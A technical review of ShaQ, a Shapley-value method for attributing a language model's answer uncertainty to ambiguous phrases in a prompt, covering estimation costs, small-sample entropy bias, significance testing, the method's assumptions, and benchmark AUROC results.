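The shares would then reflect how many readings the Generator listed for each phrase, so a phrase that the diagnosis depends on would score no higher than one that matters little. Only the Clusterer could account for clinical importance, by merging readings that make no medical difference. One could instead keep the original Answerer and ask it a fixed question about the conversation, such as which test to order next. A phrase would then receive a share only if its meaning affected that decision.

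## Estimating the values within a budget

ShaQ's grid has one cell for every combination of readings. With $n$ ambiguous phrases, $m$ readings of each and $l$ answers per cell, the model has to write $m^n \times l$ answers. Lee and colleagues use three readings and five answers per cell, so each additional phrase triples the work. The table compares the work their grid requires with that of querying the model separately for every partly clarified prompt. In that scheme each phrase has a fourth state, unclarified, so there are $4^n$ prompts.

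| Ambiguous phrases | Cells in the grid | Answers for the grid | Answers if every partly clarified prompt is queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 45 | 80 |
| 3 | 27 | 135 | 320 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,215 | 5,120 |

Lee and colleagues' main experiments with GPT-4, on questions from the AmbigQA dataset, took about 20,200 requests and 25 minutes. Their experiments with GPT-5.4 mini, on 150 pairs of sentences from the AmbiEnt dataset, took an hour and about 17,800 requests, or about 119 per pair. Repeating the work with Gemini models took another 84,300 requests. These totals include the methods compared with ShaQ, so ShaQ alone needs fewer.

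Requests for the same question begin with the same instructions and question, which make up most of the text, and differ only in the clarifications at the end. Many servers can store and reuse the results of processing this shared beginning (prefix caching), so they process only the clarifications in each new request. Lee and colleagues advise against putting several combinations of clarifications into one request, because the computation needed to relate the tokens to each other grows with the square of the request's length.

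Enouen and colleagues instead save time on generating the answers. The model often gives the same answer to different masked versions of a prompt. TextGenSHAP therefore keeps a tree of earlier answers and checks in one step whether the model would produce one of them again. The model generates an answer token by token only if the answer is new.

### Sampling orders and coalitions

Methods that delete or mask tokens need a separate prompt for every coalition. A prompt of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 coalitions, so generating ten answers for each would take more than ten million answers. The simplest approximation averages each token's credit over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Adding the tokens in one order forms 19 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 100 orders need at most 1,902 coalitions, or 19,020 answers. The error from sampling orders is inversely proportional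 to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many.

Some coalitions count far more than others toward a unit's Shapley value. In a random order, a unit is equally likely to be in any position, so each size of coalition that can precede it has the same total weight. With 40 units, the one empty coalition therefore has as much weight as all 69 billion coalitions of 19 units combined. Watson and colleagues calculate that coalitions of at most 9 or at least 30 units carry 50% of the weight, although they make up just over 0.1% of the more than 500 billion coalitions. Reaching 90% of the weight takes just over half of all coalitions.

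Even that 0.1% is nearly 600 million coalitions, so one still has to sample. And half the weight does not guarantee a good estimate, because a sample of only very small and very large coalitions could miss a word whose effect depends on having about 20 others present.

KernelSHAP, which Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues describe in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for shares such that, in every coalition, the members' shares add up as closely as possible to the coalition's value:

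$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{A} w(A)\Big[v(A) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in A} \phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(A) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|A|}\,|A|\,(n-|A|)}$$

The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, which enter through the constraint that the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In the earlier example, clarifying the country was worth 4 tenths of a bit, clarifying the date 2 tenths, and clarifying both 10 tenths. The regression finds the two numbers closest to 4 and 2 that sum to 10. These are 6 and 4, the Shapley shares.

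The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. In practice, users sample coalitions in proportion to their weights. For 20 units, a coalition of one unit has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds an unbiased version of the estimator, confidence intervals, and a rule for detecting when the estimates have settled, so users do not have to guess how many coalitions to sample.

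Watson and colleagues also use paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the units it lacks. When sampling orders, the equivalent is to use each order and its reverse. In the museum question, "the museum" contributes 0.311 bits when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so averaging one order and its reverse gives its exact share, 0.406 bits. The average is exact for any number of units if they interact only in pairs, because every other unit comes before the scored unit in exactly one of the two orders. If three or more units interact jointly, pairing can still reduce the error but generally doesn't eliminate it.

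### Sliding windows

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) limits the number of evaluations by computing Shapley values within a window of neighbouring units, while everything outside the window stays in the prompt. The window moves along one unit at a time, and each unit's final score is its average over all the windows that contain it. A window of three units on a 20-token prompt needs at most 144 evaluations. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out attribution, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley value.

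The shares from sliding windows may not add up to the total, and two units with identical roles can get different shares. Naudot and colleagues show this with four units in a row, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The full set is worth 2, the pairs $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are worth 1 each, and every other coalition is worth 0. Swapping $a$ and $c$ doesn't change the worth of any coalition, so their shares should be equal.

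| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Sliding window of two units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.25 |

(Naudot and colleagues' own window scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, because their example leaves out the units outside the window, contrary to their algorithm. The sum is wrong and $a$ and $c$ differ either way.)

Windows work worst when distant phrases depend on each other. In the question about whether a colleague and a client are in the same city, the phrases giving their locations jointly account for 1 bit. If no window contains both phrases, each gets the full bit.

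Naudot and colleagues tested their methods on prompts that listed between 4 and 10 symptoms and asked for a likely disease. They scored each coalition by how similar its answer was to the answer for the full list. Windows of three symptoms matched the Shapley values more consistently than leave-one-out attribution did, and the running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms instead of exponentially.

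### Trained estimators

Another option is to train a small neural network to predict the shares. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' Seq2SHAP does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The shares divide up a KL divergence that measures how far the input moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image. For each training example, the researchers ran the model on 512 coalitions and estimated the shares by regression. The small network learned to predict these estimates from the model's internal activations. Explaining a new answer then takes two runs of the model and one of the small network.

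Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The two methods' scores had a correlation of about 0.99, but each score averages the shares of the text and of the image for a whole question, so individual tokens' shares could agree less well. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions took 3.3 seconds, and its scores correlated slightly better with those from 1,500 coalitions than Seq2SHAP's did.

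Training also takes a lot of computation before the method saves any. The training set included 9,000 questions from one dataset alone, and evaluating 512 coalitions for each takes 4.6 million runs of the model. Attributing entropy would require training on a new value function, and if the answers were longer than one token, each coalition would need several samples. The method also needs the model's activations, which commercial services do not normally provide.

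### Random answers and the axioms

Efficiency holds because the values of the intermediate coalitions cancel when the shares are added. Naudot and colleagues point out that this fails if the program queries the model again each time it needs the same coalition's value, because the two results can differ. Suppose the value of clarifying the country is estimated as 4 when the program scores "this country" and 5 when it scores the date. The shares are then 6 and 3.5, which sum to 9.5 instead of 10.

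Caching the result for each coalition restores efficiency, so the shares again add up exactly, and for ten units it cuts the number of evaluations from 10,240 to 1,024. Averaging several answers per coalition makes the shares more stable, but the sum is still inexact if the program draws new answers each time it evaluates a coalition. For entropy, the cache has to store either the coalition's whole batch of answers or the entropy computed from it. ShaQ's grid has the same effect as a cache because every coalition reuses the same answers.

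An exact sum doesn't show that the shares are accurate. With cached values, the credits from a single random order add up exactly, but neither order of the country and the date gives the Shapley shares. Seq2SHAP gets an exact sum by adding the same amount to every unit's share, including those of units that should get nothing. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked tokens and image regions that had almost no effect on any coalition they tried. Seq2SHAP's shares for these were small but not zero, and KernelSHAP's were similar.

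Caching also leaves the sampling error in the stored values. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. They list the null player axiom as satisfied with or without caching, but only in the sense that a unit gets zero if its measured effect is zero in every coalition. This condition almost never holds in practice, because two batches of random answers rarely have exactly the same entropy, even if their inputs differ only by an irrelevant unit.

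There are therefore two errors to estimate, one from sampling the orders and one from sampling the answers. *MeClear* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of AI agents to their stored memories, treats the estimated coalition values as fixed and analyses only the error from sampling orders. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) instead treats each random draw of the data as a separate game, so the Shapley value has a mean and a variance across draws. For a language model, one would estimate that variance by repeating the whole calculation with a fresh set of answers each time.

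### Why irrelevant phrases get positive shares

If the model gives each of two answers half the time under all three clarifications of a phrase, the phrase's true share is zero. But with five samples per clarification, the first answer might appear three times under one, twice under another and four times under the last. These differences are due to chance, but the calculation counts them as an effect of the phrase.

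The cause is that entropy computed from sample proportions is too low on average. In the extreme case, a single answer always has an entropy of zero. For $N$ samples and $K$ possible answers, the standard first-order approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{H}] \approx H - \frac{K-1}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

ShaQ's mutual information is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy within each clarification. The pool has $ml$ answers, while each clarification has only $l$, so the second entropy is underestimated by more. For an irrelevant phrase the true entropies are equal, and subtracting one bias from the other leaves

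$$\frac{K-1}{2 \ln 2}\Big(\frac{1}{l} - \frac{1}{ml}\Big) = \frac{(m-1)(K-1)}{2ml \ln 2}$$

With $m = 3$, $l = 5$ and $K = 2$, this is $2/(30 \ln 2)$, or about 0.10 bits. It grows in proportion to $K - 1$. The approximation is rough for such small samples, so the table also gives the exact average, computed from the probabilities of all possible counts.

| Equally likely answers $K$ | First-order formula (bits) | Exact average (bits) |
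|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

An irrelevant phrase in a question with five plausible answers would thus score higher, on average, than "the museum" does in the museum question. The formula fails for large $K$. With 20 answers, it gives 1.83 bits, although three readings can provide at most 1.58.

This error doesn't average out over many questions, because ShaQ's contributions can't be negative and so no errors below zero offset the errors above it. With two equally likely answers, the irrelevant phrase gets a positive share in 93% of runs, since the estimate is exactly zero only if all three clarifications produce the same counts.

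The bias is also largest, and most misleading, when the model's answers vary because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The phrases then receive spurious shares, so some of the uncertainty from this lack of knowledge looks like ambiguity in the question. A user who clarifies the highlighted phrase will gain nothing. If the model always gives the same answer, every estimated entropy is zero and there is no bias.

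Each phrase's spurious share shrinks as the number of phrases grows, because the grid has more answers to pool. For two irrelevant phrases and two possible answers, the first-order bias is 0.03 bits for the phrase clarified first and 0.10 bits for the second. The Shapley value averages these to 0.06 bits per phrase. Leave-one-out attribution gives each phrase 0.10 bits, because it measures each phrase only in the last position.

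The bias can also make a real effect look smaller in attribution by deletion. In the earlier example, deleting "of this country" raised the entropy from 1.5 bits to 3, because eight names became equally likely. Ten samples usually miss some of the eight names, so the higher entropy is underestimated by more than the lower one. The phrase's estimated share is therefore about −1.1 bits on average instead of −1.5.

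The underlying bias also appears with real language models. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers per question from five models and used the semantic entropy of those answers to approximate the true value. Estimates from the usual ten answers were too low on average, and ShaQ uses only five for each combination of readings.

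### Reducing the bias

The most direct way to reduce the bias is to collect more answers, because the bias is inversely proportional to $l$. With two possible answers, taking 50 samples per combination instead of five would reduce it from about 0.1 bits to 0.01, but three phrases would then require 1,350 answers instead of 135. If the answer is one of a few fixed labels and the provider reveals token probabilities, one can compute the entropies directly from those probabilities, which eliminates this bias.

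One can also correct the estimate, most simply by subtracting the bias given by the first-order formula, with the number of observed clusters as $K$. This number is too low if some answers never appeared in the sample. Coverage methods estimate the total probability of the missing answers from the number of clusters that appeared only once. If ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, two of the ten are in clusters that appeared only once, so the estimated coverage is 80%. The method scales the observed proportions down accordingly and adjusts the entropy upwards.

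McCabe and colleagues developed a version that also works when every answer is different, where the ordinary coverage estimate fails. With ten answers per question, it reduced the mean squared error of the entropy estimate by 31% to 64% in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) propose another estimator for small samples and note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. In their simulations, the least biased methods tended to have the highest variance when there were more possible answers than samples.

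The coalition values should be computed from corrected entropies before the Shapley calculation, so that the shares still add up to the corrected total. Some shares may then be negative, which is acceptable because errors in both directions can cancel over many questions. Replacing every negative share with zero would bring back part of the bias.

### Testing a share against chance

To see how large a share chance alone would produce, one can randomly reassign the existing answers among the phrase's clarifications, recalculate the share, and repeat this many times. This needs no more answers from the model. With several phrases, one shuffles answers only among those generated under the same readings of the other phrases, which preserves the other phrases' effects.

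Suppose the first of two answers appears 4, 2 and 3 times out of five under the three clarifications. The estimated share is 0.08 bits. The average over all shuffles of the 15 answers among the clarifications is 0.12 bits, so there is no sign that the phrase matters. If the counts were 5, 4 and 0, the share would be 0.73 bits, and only 0.6% of shuffles would give a share that large. Testing many phrases calls for stronger evidence for each one, because a few will otherwise pass by chance.

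A bootstrap interval gives a range for the size of the share. One draws five answers with replacement from the five in each cell, recalculates all the shares, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The simplest interval is the middle 95% of the results, but it is unreliable here. Each resample misses even more of the possible answers than the original small sample did, which lowers the entropies within each clarification and pushes the shares up further. Since no resampled share can be negative, an interval above zero doesn't show that the phrase matters, and the shuffling test is a better way to check that.

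The bootstrap also can't measure variation that the sample missed. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, five sampled answers will all be that answer about a third of the time, and resampling them will show no variation. McCabe and Huang use bias-corrected bootstrap intervals for their own error measures because simple bootstrap intervals can be off-centre. Such a correction would also help with the shares, but it can't account for answers missing from the sample.

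Watson and colleagues offer an interval that instead shows how much a unit's share varies between inputs. They calculate the unit's share for many inputs and take the range that contains, for example, the middle 90%. The share for a new input of the same kind will then fall in that range about 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the shares. A narrow range around zero suggests that the unit rarely affects the uncertainty. The method requires a unit with a stable meaning across inputs, such as the age field in a medical form or a fixed instruction in a prompt template. For a phrase that appears in only one question, the user has to rely on shuffling and resampling that question's own answers.

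## What the results assume about the model and its answers

Collecting more answers reduces the random error in a share, but not the errors that come from false assumptions. ShaQ assumes that answers can be sorted cleanly by meaning and that the model follows the clarifications. It also assumes that the clarifications cover what users might mean, that all readings are equally likely, and that the readings of different phrases are independent. Treating the remaining uncertainty as the model's ignorance requires a further assumption. When any of these assumptions is false, the shares still add up exactly and are never negative, so they don't show that anything is wrong.

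### Clear clusters

Entropy over meanings requires each answer to belong to exactly one cluster, but some answers differ only by degree. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* gives the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate". Clustering must either merge two of these answers or treat them as no more alike than any other pair.

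Splitting one meaning into several clusters does less damage than one might expect. Let $Y$ be the meaning and $W$ the wording that the Clusterer wrongly treats as a difference. Then

$$I(Y, W; C \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + I(W; C \mid x, Y)$$

If the wording varies in the same way under every reading, the last term is zero and the split doesn't change the shares, apart from the small-sample bias, which grows with the number of clusters. The split does change the shares when the wording depends on the reading. Suppose a user asks "How long is a marathon here?", and "here" could mean Britain or France. The model might answer "26.2 miles" for Britain and "42.2 kilometres" for France. If the Clusterer separates these answers, "here" gets a full bit, although the distance is the same. Wrongly merging two meanings can only lower shares, because it discards information about the readings.

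To check the clusters, one can shuffle the existing answers, run the Clusterer again (or use a different model for it) and recalculate the shares. If the shares change much, a person needs to read through the clusters.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition* gives every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 instead of sorting answers into clusters. It puts these numbers in a matrix, divides by the number of answers and takes the entropy of the eigenvalues, which sum to 1. For two equally common answers with similarity $s$, the nonzero eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 1 bit if $s = 0$, 0.29 bits if $s = 0.9$, and 0 if the answers are identical. ShaQ's proof of non-negative shares requires only that the entropy be concave, which this one is, so one could divide it among phrases in the same way. It suits descriptions better than facts, because "22 episodes" and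 "23 episodes" look very similar even though at most one of them is right.

### Following the clarification

If the model ignores the clarifications entirely, every phrase gets a share of zero. The problem is harder to notice when the model follows them only some of the time. For example, "Who stars in The Flash?" could refer to the 1990 or the 2014 television series. Suppose the model always correctly names Grant Gustin when the clarification specifies the 2014 series, but when it specifies the 1990 series, the model names the right actor, John Wesley Shipp, only half the time and Gustin otherwise. The mixture entropy is 0.81 bits, of which the title gets 0.31. The other 0.5 bits remain after clarification and look like missing knowledge. If the model always followed the clarification, the title would get 1 bit.

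If the model gives the same answer under readings that the Generator produced to elicit different answers, that is a warning sign. One can find the cause by building the reading into the question ("Who stars in the 1990 series The Flash?"). If the answer is now Shipp, the model had the information but didn't use the clarification. If the answer is still Gustin, the model probably lacks information about the older series.

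A clarification can also reveal the answer, as "the 1990 series" would if the user had asked when the series began. The title's share would still be right, but the entropy after clarification would be zero even if the model had no information about either series.

### Covering the plausible readings

Missing readings appear to be a large source of error in practice. Hou and colleagues tested how well their whole-prompt score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, first with clarifications written by a language model and then with those supplied in the dataset. On AmbigQA, the chance that an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one rose from 0.717 to 0.898, and the average score of the ambiguous questions rose from 0.67 to 1.52. The entropy calculation was the same both times, so the improvement came from the clarifications. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent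 only after reading a Wikipedia page or two, so they are hard for a model to list from the question alone.

Hou and colleagues also ran two checks that are relevant to ShaQ. In one, they clarified the questions, then clarified the results again. The measured ambiguity fell sharply in the second round, as expected if the first had removed most of it. But the same model wrote the clarifications in both rounds, so any reading it never generated would go undetected. In the other check, they took questions with several labelled answers, treated one answer as the one the user wanted, and counted how often the model produced it under at least one clarification. This happened more often as the number of clarifications grew, but ShaQ allows at most three readings per phrase.

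Most real questions have no labelled answers. A test that doesn't need them is to ask the model the original question several times and look for answers that don't appear in ShaQ's grid. Each one may point to a reading the Generator missed or a phrase the Localizer failed to mark.

### Equally likely readings

ShaQ weights all readings equally, so a phrase that 95% of users mean one way and 5% mean another can score 1 bit, although the entropy of its readings is only 0.29 bits.

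Equal weights can also change which phrase ranks highest. Suppose every combination of readings has a different answer, so each phrase's share is the entropy of its readings. One phrase has two equally likely readings and gets 1 bit. Another has three readings with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Its share is 0.57 bits with those probabilities but 1.58 bits with equal weights, so ShaQ would rank the wrong phrase first for clarification.

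Evenly balanced questions, where no interpretation is more defensible than the others, seem hard to write even on purpose. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tried to create them by having GPT-5 remove context from clear questions, but GPT-5 struggled, and human annotators had to edit many of the questions substantially.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm allows any set of weights, but their proof that shares are never negative assumes equal weights. The proof also works with unequal weights if every average uses the same set. We can therefore easily recalculate the shares under several plausible weightings, without new answers from the model, and check whether the ranking changes.

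### The mixture and the raw prompt

ShaQ divides the mutual information in the pooled answers to the clarified prompts and never uses the answers to the original prompt. If a model always answers the original prompt with Gustin, as if "The Flash" meant the 2014 series, the entropy of those answers is zero. With the clarifications, the pooled answers name each of two actors half the time, so the mixture entropy is 1 bit, and ShaQ attributes all of it to the title. It would be false to say that the title causes 1 bit of the model's uncertainty, because the model's answers to the original prompt showed none.

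The two entropies are easier to compare if the model treats the original prompt as a mixture of the same readings with its own weights $w_c$:

$$p_{\text{raw}}(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

ShaQ replaces these weights with equal ones. For the two series, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a raw-prompt entropy of 0.47 bits, and weights of 1 and 0 give zero. The title's share is 1 bit in both cases because ShaQ ignores the difference in weights. The raw-prompt entropy can also exceed the mixture entropy. If a model guesses evenly among eight countries, its raw-prompt entropy is 3 bits, but three clarifications that each lead to a different, certain answer give a mixture entropy of only 1.58 bits.

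Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the gap is often large. They took ambiguous questions in which at least one phrase had a share above 1 and had a model rewrite them more clearly. The entropy after rewriting and the reported fall imply that the answers to the original questions had an average entropy of only about 0.45. At least one phrase in each question therefore had a share more than twice the average entropy of the answers the model actually gave.

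A large share is still useful to a user when the raw-prompt entropy is low, because it means that the model has picked one reading of the question without saying so. The share measures how much the answer would vary between users who meant different things. *Why Don't You Know?* found that ambiguity tends to lower ordinary uncertainty scores, so those scores miss such cases. To identify them, one can ask the original question ten times and report the raw-prompt entropy next to the shares. ShaQ's Answerer prompt is unsuitable for this because it tells the model to use the most common interpretation when there is no clarification.

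### Independence between phrases

The independence of ShaQ's clarifications restricts how phrases can interact. For a coalition $A$ and a phrase $k$ outside it, the chain rule gives

$$I(C_k; Y, C_A \mid x) = I(C_k; C_A \mid x) + I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$$

Independence makes the first term on the right zero, so

$$I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A) = I(C_k; Y, C_A \mid x)$$

The left side is what phrase $k$ adds to the coalition. The right side is how much one could learn about the reading of $k$ from the answer and the readings in $A$. Suppose the question is whether a colleague and a client are in the same city. The answer "yes" alone gives no information about where the colleague is, but together with the client's city it determines the colleague's city.

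Now let $B$ contain all the phrases in $A$ and some others, but not $k$. Applying the chain rule again gives

$$I(C_k; Y, C_B \mid x) = I(C_k; Y, C_A \mid x) + I(C_k; C_{B \setminus A} \mid x, Y, C_A)$$

The last term is never negative, so a phrase adds at least as much to the larger coalition as to the smaller one. Leave-one-out attribution uses the largest coalition, while the Shapley value averages over coalitions of every size, so a phrase's leave-one-out score is never below its Shapley share. This holds for ShaQ's estimates as well as the true values, because every coalition uses the same grid of answers.

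It also follows that clarifying any group of phrases alone achieves at most the sum of their shares. In any order of arrival, each phrase in the group joins a coalition at least as large as it would if the phrases outside the group were absent, so it adds at least as much. A user who clarifies only the highlighted phrases should often expect to gain less than the combined shares of those phrases.

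One of Lee and colleagues' illustrations doesn't fit this result. In it, ShaQ marks both of the phrases in a question that need clarifying, and leave-one-out attribution doesn't. With the same grid and cut-off, leave-one-out attribution would also mark any phrase that ShaQ marks. Lee and colleagues describe estimating leave-one-out scores by sampling answers to partly clarified prompts, where the model can answer using one reading of the unclarified phrase without stating it. If they did that here, the two methods differ in how they query the model as well as in how they divide the total.

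### Phrases that overlap

ShaQ can represent phrases that matter jointly, but not phrases that make each other redundant. Yet Lee and colleagues use redundancy to motivate the method. Their example involves a bank robber and a riverbank, and the user asks whether the man went to the bank to make a deposit. The combination of the bank robber and the riverbank stays in ShaQ's grid.

The example shows no redundancy even without the robber at the riverbank. Suppose the model answers "yes" only for a customer at a financial bank. The table gives scores in bits for the full grid and for a grid that omits the robber at the riverbank and weights the other three combinations equally. The two phrases score equally in each grid.

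| Combinations included | Total to divide | Shapley share of each phrase | Leave-one-out score of each phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.811 | 0.406 | 0.500 |
| All except the robber at the riverbank | 0.918 | 0.459 | 0.667 |

Removing the impossible combination increases the amount by which the leave-one-out scores exceed the total. The answer is "yes" only if both phrases have the right reading, and this joint effect is larger than the overlap.

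Two ambiguous phrases are redundant when the reading of one determines the reading of the other. In the question "In football, how many minutes of normal play are there in the final?", "football" could mean soccer or American football, and "the final" could mean the World Cup final or the Super Bowl. Only two combinations make sense, with answers of 90 and 60 minutes. Clarifying either phrase removes the whole bit of uncertainty, so clarifying the other as well adds nothing. Each phrase therefore has a Shapley share of half a bit and a leave-one-out score of zero.

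ShaQ would also query the model about the World Cup final in American football and the Super Bowl in soccer. The shares, in bits, then depend on how the model responds to these contradictions.

| Treatment of the contradictory combinations | Share of "football" | Share of "the final" | Entropy left after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The model follows "football" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
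| The model follows "the final" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The model guesses between 90 and 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the model follows "football", a user would wrongly conclude that specifying the final wouldn't help. If the model guesses, half a bit of uncertainty seems to come from missing knowledge, even though the model answers both sensible versions perfectly.

In ShaQ's grid, a phrase never contributes less because another is already clear. The grid therefore cannot produce the pattern that Lee and colleagues describe in an appendix, where partly redundant phrases share the uncertainty if their effects are symmetric, and otherwise more of it goes to the phrase with the richer readings or the larger effect. Their description is reasonable for Shapley values in general. When most of the uncertainty in the grid goes to one phrase, this may only show which of two conflicting statements the model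 followed.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the readings of different phrases can be "tightly coupled", and for future work they propose a "Premise Generation Checker" that removes logically inconsistent combinations. One reason they give for sampling the readings independently is that it keeps the shares non-negative. The shares would still be non-negative after filtering if every average used the probabilities of the remaining combinations, because conditional mutual information is non-negative for any joint distribution.

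Users can apply such a filter themselves by asking a model whether the statements in each combination could all be true, then dropping the impossible combinations and recalculating. For two phrases with three readings each, this takes nine short requests. Each combination dropped before its answers are generated avoids generating five answers.

### What remains after clarification

The entropy left after clarification measures the model's ignorance only if ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. This assumption fails when a prompt asks the model to report the toss of a fair coin. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, call this kind of uncertainty task variability, and neither a clearer prompt nor a better model would remove it. *Why Don't You Know?* includes questions with several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the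 English Civil War". A model that knows both factions and names each half the time has 1 bit of entropy, all of which would count as ignorance.

The way the program picks tokens also adds uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia question about a cartoon version of The Addams Family. A Gemma model always named the right voice actor when it picked the most probable token each time, but sometimes named another actor when it sampled at random. ShaQ samples its answers at random, so some of the leftover entropy may come from the sampling.

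Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025, *Position*) point out that many methods define epistemic uncertainty as whatever is left after subtracting the aleatoric part. These methods then count any source of uncertainty they don't list as epistemic. When there is only one model, the Bayesian calculation makes the opposite mistake and counts uncertainty from missing knowledge as aleatoric, as Lin, Lan and colleagues note (2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*).

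To test whether the remaining entropy comes from missing knowledge, one can add a reliable text that contains the answer and ask the clarified question again. Entropy from missing knowledge should largely disappear, while the coin toss's entropy stays at 1 bit. Repeating the question with less randomness in sampling shows how much of the remaining entropy depends on that randomness. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a second language model the conflicting answers and asks it whether the cause is ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. If knowledge is missing, the second model also names the missing facts.

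### Finer divisions of uncertainty

Several groups have replaced the two-way split with longer lists of sources of uncertainty. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, separate four sources, including errors that arise while the model writes its answer. The table compares the lists.

| Work | Sources of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Missing knowledge; several valid answers; ambiguous input |
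| Taparia and colleagues | Ambiguous input; missing knowledge; random choice of tokens |
| Guo and colleagues | Wording of the question; ambiguous input; missing knowledge; slips while generating the answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Underspecified prompt; model quality; task variability; different wordings of one answer |
| Lin and colleagues | Ambiguous input; missing knowledge; unreliable tools or surroundings; errors accumulated over many steps; errors passed between AI agents |

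Even when papers identify the same source of uncertainty, they can label it differently. Zhang and colleagues call the uncertainty from an underspecified prompt epistemic, because adding information to the prompt reduces it, while Lee and colleagues call it aleatoric.

These sources of uncertainty also don't generally add up to a total to divide. Taparia and colleagues measure each source by varying it while holding the others fixed, using five paraphrases of the question, five versions of the model with slightly different extra training, and five random samples of the answer. They warn that the three scores are not parts of a sum, since an ambiguous prompt can also make the sampled answers vary more.

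A score may not measure what its name suggests. On trivia questions, where missing knowledge is an obvious cause of error, Taparia and colleagues' knowledge score predicted wrong answers no better than chance for either model tested (0.499 and 0.498, where chance is 0.5). Their input score did much better, at 0.705 and 0.761. But it relies on paraphrases meant to keep the question's meaning, so it measures sensitivity to wording and may miss a phrase like "this country", which stays ambiguous in every paraphrase.

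Guo and colleagues have the model paraphrase the question, clarify it, answer it and then check its answer. Their measure of missing knowledge is the entropy of the checked answers. On three datasets, it scored 0.868 to 0.955 at identifying questions the model often got wrong, while their measure of ambiguity stayed near chance, at 0.448 to 0.526. They attribute the ambiguity measure's weak result on two of the datasets to the questions being short and clear. However, the knowledge measure has the same weakness as ShaQ's remainder, because checking an answer can't reduce uncertainty about a random outcome such as a coin toss.

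## Testing whether the attributions are right

Testing an attribution directly requires inputs whose source of uncertainty is already known. The two datasets in Lee and colleagues' main experiments do not provide this. AmbigQA's annotators rewrote each ambiguous question as several specific ones and answered each, but they did not mark the phrase that made the original ambiguous. AmbiEnt consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its annotators labelled a pair ambiguous if different readings led to different verdicts, but they did not score individual phrases.

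Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They instead test whether the sum of a question's shares, or its largest share, is higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones. Neither number depends on which phrase gets which share, so shuffling the shares among each question's phrases would not change the test's results. The sum also doesn't depend on using the Shapley value, because any rule that divides the total exactly gives the same sum.

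### Telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones

The usual score for this test is the AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous input scores higher than a random clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. For AmbigQA, Lee and colleagues followed Hou and colleagues' procedure, which samples 200 questions. They took 150 items from AmbiEnt, half of them ambiguous. They also repeated the tests using other models to write and cluster the answers.

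| Dataset and model | ShaQ, sum of shares | ShaQ, largest share | Input clarification ensembling | Leave-one-out, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.504 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.646 | |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.642 | 0.630 | 0.634 | |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.617 | |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.554 | 0.490 |
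| AmbiEnt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.720 | 0.724 | 0.507 | 0.532 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.513 | 0.386 |

ShaQ's advantage on AmbigQA is small. With about 100 questions of each kind, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so ShaQ's lead of 0.05 with GPT-4 could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4 mini, the older method did slightly better. Counting how often GPT-4 repeated its first answer scored 0.609, about the same as input clarification ensembling.

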